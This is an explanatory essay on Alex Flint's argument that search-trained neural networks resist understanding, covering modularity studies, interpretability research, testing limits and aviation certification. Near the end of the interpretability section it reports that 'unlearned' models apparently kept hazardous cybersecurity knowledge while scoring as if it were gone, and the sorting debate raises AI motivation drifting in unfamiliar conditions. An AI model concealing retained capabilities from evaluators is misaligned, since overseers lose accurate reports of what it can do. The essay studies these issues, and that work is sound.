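# Alex Flint's "Search versus design": why artifacts found by search resist understanding

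## What does "Search versus design" argue?

*Search versus design* is an essay that Alex Flint published in August 2020 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. Flint is an independent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The essay divides engineering into two methods. In design, people learn what their materials can do and build an artifact (anything made for a purpose, such as a bridge, a program or an air conditioner) from parts they can explain to one another. In search, they write down a measure of success, have a machine try or adjust many candidates, and keep whatever scores best. Flint argues that search produces artifacts that work but that people cannot understand, that nobody can properly trust a sophisticated artifact without understanding it, and that researchers should therefore find out how to automate design.

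The search Flint has most in mind is the training of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers, its parameters, which may run to billions. The engineer chooses an objective function, a formula that scores the network's performance on some examples, such as by measuring the error in its labels for a set of photographs. A computer then works out the gradient of that error, which gives, for each parameter, how much the error would change if the parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the error, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough steps the network may tell cats from dogs very well, although nobody decided how it should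 do so.

### Origin and reception

Flint first drew the contrast in June 2020, in a reply to "Inaccessible Information", an essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried about information a model might contain that its makers cannot check. Flint imagined a civilization that has machine learning but not Newton's physics. Its model predicts the motion of the planets accurately, but its people cannot find the law of gravity in the model's parameters, or reward a true explanation over a merely plausible one.

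Flint then pointed out that this procedure is odd by the standards of ordinary manufacturing. It would be strange to visit a chopstick factory and find one department making chopsticks of all shapes while another graded each pair and sent back only the grade. Machine learning works roughly like that. Toothbrushes, railways, microwaves and aeroplanes were designed, with search used at most for some components. So Flint objected when Christiano described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of intelligent agents, as hoping to find some other way to build powerful AI. Flint's objection was that another way, design, already exists and produced nearly everything in the house. Christiano answered that AI has no record of competitive designs to copy, and that the main reason for optimism was that future designers might be AI systems. Two months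 later, Flint's longer essay ended with much the same hope.

Each year, LessWrong users vote on posts from about two years earlier to see which have lasted. According to the forum's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, 121 of them received a review and so reached the final round, and 211 users voted. In *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review* (2021), Pace gave Flint's essay +4, the middle of three vote sizes, meaning roughly "important", and listed it among posts there had been no time to review. Another reader did review it and voted +9, the largest size, meaning roughly "extremely important". That reader thought the essay looked at the alignment problem clearly and from a slightly different angle than other discussions, and liked its definition of an abstraction layer best. *Book Launch* (2023), the forum's announcement of a printed collection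 called *The Carving of Reality*, lists the essay among 43 essays. The vote shows that some readers found the essay valuable, but it is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### The design loop

Flint models design as alternating between construction and factorization. Construction means putting existing materials together until something works. Factorization means rearranging the result into parts that can each be described briefly and accurately.

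Materials here include anything a builder can use without knowing how it works inside. Someone building a shed needs to know that a two-by-four is strong enough, can be cut to any length or angle, and will not bend, but not how the sawmill cut it. Similarly, a programmer who stores data in Postgres, a widely used database program, thinks in terms of "rows" and "tables". One command adds a row to a table, and another retrieves it. These terms leave out where the bits are stored in the computer's memory. Flint calls such descriptions stories, and programmers keep using them because they are helpful.

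A new program often starts as one long function. The programmer adds a call to a remote service, runs it, and prints the result, partly to see if it works and partly to learn what the documentation left out. In this way, construction provides evidence about the materials. Once the pieces run, the programmer splits the long function into short ones, each with a line of description. A fiddly stretch of code for gradient descent might become a function with a note saying that it takes a certain kind of objective and a starting point and returns the minimum. The programmer can then forget the many subtle details, remember only the note, and continue building with the new functions as materials.

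The loop can go wrong in either direction. Too much construction produces what programmers call spaghetti code. Flint compares it to a house where people keep adding electrical cables and never remove the old ones. By the time anyone has traced the last cable, they have forgotten the first. People misuse parts because they no longer remember how they work, which causes bugs, and work slows to dull trial and error, which Flint notes in a footnote is effectively search.

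The opposite mistake is to factorize before building anything. Some software companies design an elaborate set of components for a problem they do not yet understand, then start building each one. They have to guess what they would have learned from building first, and they guess wrong. Flint attributes both mistakes to the limited complexity a human mind can hold, whether it is trying to remember a tangled system or foresee a finished one. A healthy loop therefore strictly limits how much anyone must hold in mind to understand a given piece, while taking in as much evidence about the materials as possible.

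Search lacks half of this loop. It alternates between evaluation, which computes the objective and its gradient, and construction, which changes the parameters. No step reorganizes the artifact to help a reader understand it. Search doesn't need such a step, because trial and error works just as well on a tangled artifact as on a tidy one. Flint thinks the vast majority of possible artifacts are tangled, so search will normally find a tangled one.

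### Stories, layers and glue

"Search versus design" defines a *helpful story* as a description of an artifact that is both simple and accurate. An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction needed to combine them.

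Flint uses "simple" differently from computer scientists, who often measure simplicity by description length, the number of symbols needed to write a thing down. Things with short descriptions aren't always easy for people to understand. A set of interlinked database tables has a long description but maps onto ideas most people already have, whereas a ring in abstract algebra (a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey a few rules) takes a few lines to describe and baffles newcomers. Later in the essay, Flint suggests a better measure, which is the length of the shortest description in terms of concepts a particular person already has, leaving out the length of describing those concepts. Simplicity then depends on the reader, so the same artifact could be comprehensible to a database engineer and opaque to a mathematician.

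Flint calls a story accurate if a person can treat the artifact as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. The story must be useful without being manipulative, and as far as possible it should show in which direction it is imprecise. Predicting the artifact's behaviour is not enough, because a story could do that and still give a builder no idea how to use the artifact in something larger. Accuracy therefore depends on what happens to people who rely on the story. This implies, though Flint does not discuss it, that the same story can be accurate for one use and inaccurate for another, so nobody can certify it once and for all.

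A car is the model case of a comprehensible artifact. It comes with simple and accurate stories about how to drive it. The engine has its own stories, many of them in the owner's manual, and it also divides into parts that can be described. Flint gives a practical reason. Many engineers had to share the work, so they had to divide the car into parts that each could explain to the others.

A tree is not comprehensible in this sense. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and still do not fully understand how they work. Flint grants that trees and human bodies contain subsystems, presumably because a genome can hold only so much information, so natural selection somewhat favors separable parts. But they are still far harder to understand than a car.

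The cat-or-dog classifier falls between the two and shows why Flint needs two definitions. It is easy to turn into an abstraction layer. The story is that you put in an image in the right format and get back a label with a probability, and a programmer can build on that without thinking about the network's internals. But nobody knows how to split the network into crisp subsystems with stories of their own, so it is not a comprehensible artifact.

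The clause about limited construction refers to what Flint calls the glue, which joins an artifact's parts into a whole. Builders can factorize part of the glue too, but not all of it, because at some depth there must be raw machinery that carries out the task, or the artifact would consist of descriptions of descriptions. Someone who only uses an artifact can ignore the glue, but someone who wants to know whether the stories are true has to go down layer by layer, checking that the parts, joined as they are, behave as the story describes. If every layer has a fixed maximum of glue, a large artifact takes longer to check than a small one, but no single check is harder. Without that maximum, almost anything would meet the definition. One could call the classifier's individual multiplications its comprehensible parts and count the millions of connections between them as glue.

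### Five hours on a Go script

In an appendix, Flint offers modest evidence that people do work this way. Flint spent about five hours over three days writing a small program in Go, stopping every ten minutes to note the current task, how it had come up and how it was going. The program sets up projects on Google's cloud service from a single configuration file that gives the project's name, its billing account and the services to switch on.

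The most telling episode was a mistake about an error code. One request to Google's service kept returning error 403, "Forbidden", which by convention signals a problem with permissions, so Flint spent some time changing how the program logged in. The service in fact returned 403 for any project that did not exist yet. Flint had not read Google's documentation on this point and had applied a familiar story to an unfamiliar material. The story was inaccurate in the essay's sense, because acting on it led to a surprise. Flint corrected it through construction, by having the half-finished program print the raw replies and trying identifiers of projects that did and did not exist.

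Flint was most struck by how little this work resembled search. It felt like following known recipes, and the time went into looking things up and trying calls to pin down the specifics. A search needs its objective before it can start, but Flint's goal became clearer during the work. For example, Flint settled the exact layout of the configuration file only while writing the code to read it.

Flint did not set out to test a hypothesis, and lists several reasons for caution. A search might have been running below conscious awareness. The real planning might have happened over the previous year or so, when the need for such a script came up several times. The task also involved many calls to outside services and hardly any algorithms, so a programming puzzle might have felt quite different. One could add that Flint both proposed the theory and was the subject of the study. The notes don't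 fit the loop especially well either, since Flint spent most of the five hours on construction and factorized in only a few places, notably in code that repeatedly checks whether Google has finished creating a project and gives up after a time limit. Flint reasonably explains that the existing libraries were already concise, and that it made sense to find out whether the script could work at all before tidying it. But the appendix is better read as an illustration of the model than as support for it.

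### The argument in steps

Flint does not number the premises. Set out in order, they run as follows.

1. Search constructs and evaluates, but it does not factorize.
2. Artifacts that nobody has factorized are hard for people to understand, and explaining them afterwards is much harder than building them to be explained.
3. Tests alone can justify trust in a simple artifact. A sophisticated one, such as an aircraft or an advanced AI system, people must understand before they can decide whether to trust it.
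4. Search speeds up as computing power grows, while design stays at the pace of human thought. Left alone, search will therefore produce the powerful AI systems, and there will be a great deal of money in deploying them whether or not anyone understands them.
5. Therefore researchers should try to automate design, so that it can compete with search and still yield artifacts people can understand.

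Flint more or less defines search as having no factorizing step. Whether its products have separable parts anyway is an empirical question, and the concession about trees and bodies partly grants that they can. The premise about trust rests on engineering practice and intuition, chiefly the discomfort of staking lives on a neural network even though it has sorted every test list of integers correctly. The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. Someone who accepted only the first three could decide to go back to designing AI by hand, and Flint would reply that hand design is falling behind search.

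In the conclusion of *Search versus design*, Flint describes two alternatives to automated design and wishes the people pursuing them well. The first is to make search safe. Flint includes three programmes in this group: Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, which uses imitation learning to build up human abilities gradually; assistance games, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which drop the requirement to fix an objective before optimization begins; and Geoffrey Irving's proposal to have AI systems scrutinize each other's claims in front of a human judge. The second is to design AI by hand with as much human thought as possible, starting from a theory of intelligent agency. Flint understands this to be MIRI's approach.

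Christiano's programme is related to the factored cognition hypothesis of Andreas Stuhlmüller and Christiano, which holds that human thinking can be split into episodes of a few minutes with little communication between them. Flint's proposal splits up artifacts rather than thoughts, but Flint suspects a deeper link between the two, since the structure of software often mirrors that of the company that wrote it.

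Flint suggests automating design either by changing machine learning so that it produces stories along with artifacts, or by watching engineers at work and automating what they do. The essay gives no method for either. Flint admits to not really knowing what design is, and finds factorization, the step that search lacks, the more mysterious half of design.

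## Does search produce artifacts that people cannot take apart?

Flint gives two reasons for expecting search to produce tangled artifacts. The first is that well-structured artifacts are rare among the possible ones. Nearly all the text files that contain a valid Python program would be spaghetti code, and someone going through them would take a very long time to reach one that could pass review at a software company. Flint presumes that the same holds for neural networks, so that only a tiny subset of the networks that training could find have an internal structure people could follow. The second reason is that even if training started inside that subset, each gradient step would probably lead further away from it unless someone worked to stay there.

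### Counting and sampling

The chance that search finds a comprehensible artifact depends on how common such artifacts are among those that score well enough, and on how strongly search favors them. If one in a million is comprehensible and search picks evenly, it will find a comprehensible one about once in a million runs. More generally, if c is the comprehensible share and search is b times as likely to land on any given comprehensible artifact as on any given tangled one, the chance of a comprehensible result is bc/(bc + 1 − c). With c still at one in a million, a b of a million raises that chance to about a half. The argument therefore needs a value for b, which can't be found by counting the possibilities.

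Large biases are normal in machine learning. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label a hundred new photographs as cats or dogs, and a big enough network could fit its training photographs perfectly while giving almost any of those labellings. In practice, a trained network gets most of the new photographs right, not just the half that counting labellings would predict, because training strongly favors networks that have picked up real patterns. That bias needn't favor readable networks, since a network could pick up a real pattern in a way nobody can follow. But it does mean that counting the possibilities gives only a starting guess about readability, and that people have to look inside the results to find out.

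The point about gradient steps has a similar gap, because gradient steps aren't random. A random step in a space with billions of dimensions would almost certainly leave a thin surface, but a gradient step goes in the direction that lowers the error. If many later parts of a network rely on one good edge detector, a change that helps one of them but spoils the detector for the rest will usually raise the error, so training will tend to preserve the detector. Whether training leads away from readable structure depends on whether that structure helps performance, and Flint does not argue that readable structure never helps.

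### Modules without a designer

One commenter on *Search versus design* objected that biological systems are highly modular, meaning they divide into parts that interact much more internally than with one another. The commenter expected deep learning to produce fairly modular minds too, suggesting as a reason that search works better when it can change one part of a system without disturbing the others.

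Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, had made a related argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly Hora is working on.

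Suppose there is a 1% chance of interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part, and let q = 0.99 be the chance of no interruption. To add n parts in a row, a watchmaker must first add n − 1 and then try one more, starting again from nothing if that try fails. If E(n) is the expected number of steps, then E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + (1 − q)E(n), so E(n) = (q^−n − 1)/(1 − q). Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row, which takes about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten and 111 assemblies per watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the final one), which makes about 1,200 steps.

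Hora is therefore about 2,000 times faster. Simon estimated about 4,000 because he compared the work each watchmaker loses in an interrupted attempt, about 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts are not interrupted and take all ten steps, so Hora's average attempt takes nearly ten steps rather than five.

The parable shows how a process that doesn't select for explainability can still favor artifacts made of parts. It fits evolution better than gradient descent, because a network doesn't fall apart when training is paused, and every step starts from a complete network that already works to some degree. Also, Hora's subassemblies only have to hold together, not be easy to understand.

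Simulated evolution gives more direct but mixed evidence. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), which the objecting reader quoted, draws on a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon. Proteins have subunits that still function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Yet genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution in a computer, normally produce a mess. Kashtan and Alon got modular circuits only when they changed the goal every 20 generations by swapping one or two of its pieces and keeping the rest. The post suggests that natural environments do something similar. Animals face new foods without having to breathe differently, so they have separate guts and lungs. A ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, has had nearly the same job throughout its evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious function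 of their own.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modularity can evolve without a changing goal. They evolved small networks to detect whether certain shapes appeared on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". In 50 runs they selected only for correct answers. In 50 others they also favored networks with less wiring, measured by the summed squared length of the connections, though wiring influenced selection only a quarter of the time.

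After 25,000 generations, the networks with a wiring cost scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. Those without one scored 0.18. When the researchers split each network into its two most separate modules, the left and right inputs were in different modules in 56% of the runs with a wiring cost and in none of the runs without one. The typical network with a wiring cost classified every pattern correctly, while the typical one without it classified 98% correctly. When the task changed to detecting whether a shape appeared on *either* half, networks that had evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

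Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks across the range, from tangled to modular, so selection for correct answers gave no reason to prefer the modular ones. That supports part of Flint's argument, since selecting for performance alone led to tangles. His broader claim, that any process not explicitly optimizing for comprehensibility will produce unwieldy artifacts by default, fits less well, because adding a pressure only for short connections produced modular networks. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found in later simulations that a connection cost also produced modules within modules, which is closer to the nested structure of Flint's car. Without that cost, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task itself was hierarchical. These were tiny networks on tasks that mostly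 divide neatly, so the results show that a bias toward modular structure is possible, but not how strong it is in a large language model.

Flint answered the objection by saying that modularity is only part of what people need. Flint suggested that comprehensibility is modularity plus stories, meaning that the artifact must divide into subsystems and someone must also have an account of what they do. This seems right, but it weakens the original complaint, which was that artifacts found by search lack good parts. Flint now allows that they may have parts but lack an account of them. That is a smaller problem, because people can try to write the account afterwards.

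### An evolved circuit and a designed one

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a chip whose logic cells users can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit used a patch of 100 cells and had to give one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. Thompson's computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played the tones, and bred from those that told them apart best. The chip had no clock to keep the cells in step, though an engineer would normally want one.

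The circuit worked after several thousand generations. Thompson then held each cell fixed in turn to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but a few did even though no chain of wires connected them to the output, so they presumably acted through the physics of the silicon in some other way. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson loaded the same settings onto a different patch of the chip. Engineers rely on the story that a cell affects only what they wire it to. That story is accurate for people who build within its limits, but the search was not restricted to those limits, so the usual wiring diagram could not explain the circuit.

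In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a designed artifact, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They simulated the processor running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring and could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with a brain. They mapped the connections, looked for correlations between transistors, and removed transistors one by one to see which games still started.

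Some transistors were essential to *Donkey Kong* and to neither of the other games. They carry out small general steps, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for only one of the games tested. No engineer designed them for *Donkey Kong*, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call them the *Donkey Kong* transistors. The other methods also found real patterns in the activity but did not recover the processor's organization as its designers would describe it.

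A designed artifact can be nearly as hard to understand as an evolved one when its documentation is missing. Another commenter made the same point to Flint by imagining a pile of smartphones sent to Isaac Newton, who would struggle to understand them. Flint agreed that comprehensibility depends on the artifact and its documentation together, and proposed sending Newton the documentation as well. Since some people alive today understand smartphones by the age of 30, Newton could presumably have learned to in less than 30 years.

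Failing to understand a neural network doesn't show that it has no good parts, because similar methods fail on a processor that certainly has them. And if researchers find a neuron whose removal spoils one behaviour, they may have found the equivalent of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. People could look up how the 6502 works, but nobody has a manual for a trained network.

### What researchers have found in trained networks

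Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model functions after it has been trained. When Flint wrote, the most encouraging example was *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied circuits in a network that labels photographs. A circuit is a small set of connected units that carries out an identifiable step. They traced how the network built a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Flint found the work exciting but the progress slow. It had taken years to identify a few elementary operations in a network that receives one image and gives one label, and he thought more advanced systems would surely contain logic many levels deeper.

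Networks were also hard to take apart because some neurons, their individual units, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, individual neurons are the wrong units to interpret. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a network's activity as a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

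Anthropic (2025) built on this approach with attribution graphs. Its researchers replaced parts of a language model with a more readable substitute made of features, then graphed which features influenced which others on a single prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

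In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as compact as explanations in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, which involves choices such as "is" or "are", a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. In a second test, on cities, states and capitals, small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and adjusting them changed the model's answer. Arora and colleagues did not need a second model to stand in for the network, so their findings are more likely to reflect the network itself.

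Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing as a working hypothesis that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped to develop ways of probing single neurons at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share. That neuron is in the image network InceptionV1, where early researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data.

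Engineers made those improvements to help deep layers learn, and readability was a side effect. It was also a side effect of the wiring cost, but this network does something useful. If the pattern holds up, it is strong evidence against Flint's expectation that search will leave the region of readable designs unless someone works to keep it there.

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied a language model that sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to a few specialized subnetworks. For each token, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen subnetworks and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. They also grouped the situations in which each neuron matters, and found that most neurons have one main role and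 that a short description of that role is enough to predict when the neuron will fire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, asked what each neuron adds to the model's prediction when it fires, whereas much of the earlier work had described neurons by what makes them fire. One neuron in an open model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

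Cammarata also co-wrote the Goodfire paper, so the two are not independent. But findings from Arora's group and Anthropic support the same conclusion, and it is now hard to maintain that trained networks have no parts people can understand.

### From readable parts to a full account

A person can read many of a model's parts and still be far from understanding the model. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Both figures can be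 roughly right, just as a person might know the main meaning of nine in ten words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal contract written in it.

The new work has mostly been about parts, while Flint's definition of a comprehensible artifact also limits the glue that joins them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which extended Goodfire's test to 23 open models, suggests that the amount of glue grows with the model. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so someone tracing a single prediction in it has far more to follow, even if every neuron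 is well labeled.

Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. Flint would probably call that a partial success, because each piece of the explanation is readable but there are many pieces.

A further problem is that a neuron's description may not hold beyond the text used to write and check it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but returned to the original reasons for studying circuits, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating it in future models. A neuron that does one thing throughout the text researchers used could do something else on a kind of prompt that text didn't contain, and people most want a warning about behaviour on unusual prompts.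 It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the leading companies' closed models, whose architectures are not public.

An incomplete account can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to look for harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The neurons indicated that most of the unlearning methods had hidden this knowledge without removing it, even though the models' lower scores on questions about the subject suggest that it is gone.

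## What can a system be trusted to do when nobody understands how it works?

Companies can deploy a network long before anyone fully understands how it works. Until then, they rely mostly on black-box testing, which checks only a system's outputs on chosen inputs. *Search versus design* accepts such testing for simple artifacts but uses a sorting example to argue that it isn't enough for sophisticated ones.

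### The sorting network

An engineer needs a program that sorts lists of integers but has never come across the standard algorithms. A single wrong output will kill many people. The engineer can write the program by hand or train a neural network. Sorting suits a network unusually well because the engineer knows exactly what a sorted list is, so the training examples contain no mistakes, and a computer can generate as many as needed. Suppose the trained network then passes every test.

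Flint would still not rely on the network where lives are at stake. Any set of tests leaves infinitely many lists untried, and the network might fail on lists that are longer, or contain larger integers, than any it was tested on.

Before relying on the network, Flint would examine the operations in each layer, watch how it processes each integer, and write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces of it. Flint would then try to understand the whole network from these notes and decide, perhaps with a formal verification method, whether it sorts correctly. Researchers have since done much of this for very small networks. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in today's language models, that sorts ten numbers between 0 and 50. In the idealized account, one circuit favors the smallest number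 larger than the one just written, and another copies that number to the output.

### What a clean test record shows

If a system passes N independent tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/N of inputs. A system that fails on a fraction p of inputs has a (1 − p)^N chance of passing all N tests, and this chance is 5% when p is about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After three million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a million, or about 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

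That is a minor problem for a sorting network, since a computer can run billions of tests quickly. It is much worse for flight software, where each test takes flying time, real or simulated. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is no more than one per billion flight hours. To support that figure, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), concludes that confirming such low failure rates by testing is not feasible. It adds that a majority vote among separately written programs does not help, because testers cannot assume that the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

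Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar programs, and found it too weak to support such tiny failure rates. This is a difficulty for Flint as well as for the testers, because engineers who understand a system have good reason to trust it more but no accepted way to turn their understanding into a failure rate like one in a billion.

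The 3/N bound also holds only if the inputs the system receives in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. For the sorting network this is the bigger problem, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

### Longer lists and unusual lists

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment very close to Flint's thought experiment. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different integers drawn at random. Each network trained on about 246 million lists, nearly all of them new, and reached perfect accuracy early in training. Yet the networks learned two different algorithms, depending on their starting parameters.

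The difference appeared when the researchers removed the second attention layer, one of the two places where a network compares numbers at different positions in the list. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while others got almost nothing right. The networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that used only one could not.

Even at the original length, the one-layer solutions could not sort a run of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 31 to 46 in scrambled order. If the integers went from 1 to 100, a random draw of 16 would produce such a run about once in 16 quadrillion lists, so random testing would almost certainly never find the flaw. The 3/N bound would still be correct, but someone sorting page numbers or invoices might run into the flaw on the first day. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighboring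 numbers, so this weakness also helps explain why the solutions failed on them.

These results support Flint's caution, since two networks with identical test records worked in different ways and only one was safe to use on longer lists. But a tester who thought to try consecutive integers would have caught the problem without looking inside the networks. Knowing which layers a network uses is also not enough to judge it. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the ones that relied on a single attention layer did better on longer lists. To judge a network, one also has to know why its mechanism works, and the researchers offer parts of their own explanation as hypotheses.

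These networks have one symbol for each integer in a fixed range, so nobody can enter a larger integer.

Results on other tasks are mixed too. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, even with 3 billion parameters, but models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) finds that longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than a larger number of short ones, which gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this.

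Yang and colleagues proved that testing every input up to some length cannot, in general, settle what a system can be trusted to do. They studied idealized transformers that accept or reject strings of symbols, and asked how long the strings must get before two different networks of limited size are sure to disagree on one. For networks with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a safe upper limit on that length. If one could, it would also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do. Such a limit does exist for real computers, which store numbers with fixed precision, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network, so exhaustive testing could not reach it for any but a tiny network.

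### Does every output have to be right?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, objected to the example. Shah agreed that an ordinary sorting algorithm would be best, but would choose a network that had passed several million tests over a human sorter, provided the inputs would not change. Shah would still prefer a system in which one wrong output is not a catastrophe.

Flint called the human sorter a low standard, because people are terrible at repetitive work. Shah thought it was the right standard for a decision at the margin, since nuclear reactors and factories already depend on people. In Shah's view, the sensible response to a system that killed many beings whenever a human made a sorting mistake would be to redesign it. Shah suspected that the example got its emotional force from this artificial requirement, and proposed as a general rule that people should distrust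 a story about AI that would seem ridiculous if told about humans, unless they can name a relevant difference between the two.

Flint conceded that the requirement was unrealistic, but held that advanced AI must have some properties that never fail. For example, it should never push the atmosphere's temperature outside the range people can survive. If that is the wrong property, Flint argued, there must be a correct one, perhaps about how the system chooses its actions. People would have to look inside the system to be sure that such a property always holds.

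Shah agreed that a guarantee of good intentions would be nice, but did not think of intent as a tight constraint that each output must satisfy. An AI system would not rethink its goals before every small action, just as people do not accidentally jump into volcanoes. Shah worried more that a system's motivation might change in some strange situation, or drift from what people want as the world became less like its training. Human assistants carry similar risks, but Shah would still be glad to have one with good intentions. Shah accepted that the bar should be higher for AI, because people will hand over more and more decisions to it.

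I think Shah has the better argument about sorting. Conceding this matters because a system that tolerates occasional errors can work with parts that are far from perfect.

But tests under familiar conditions cannot rule out the danger Shah describes, a motivation that changes in unfamiliar conditions. AI systems also differ from people because a company can run a million copies of one model, and all of them will tend to fail on the same input. Using one copy to check another therefore gives less protection than a second person would.

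### How regulators treat learned parts of aircraft

Flint supports the premise about trust by analogy with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which relies on both tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works when it approves a new aircraft. This account is broadly right for conventional software. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA accepts, developers of the most critical programs must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to the requirements. The standard does not require them to prove a failure rate by testing.

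Trained networks fit this scheme badly because individual parameters don't implement individual requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stop learning before use from those that continue to learn in service, and recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. In a more detailed 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data cover them, and give measurable bounds on how well the system generalizes. It also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them.

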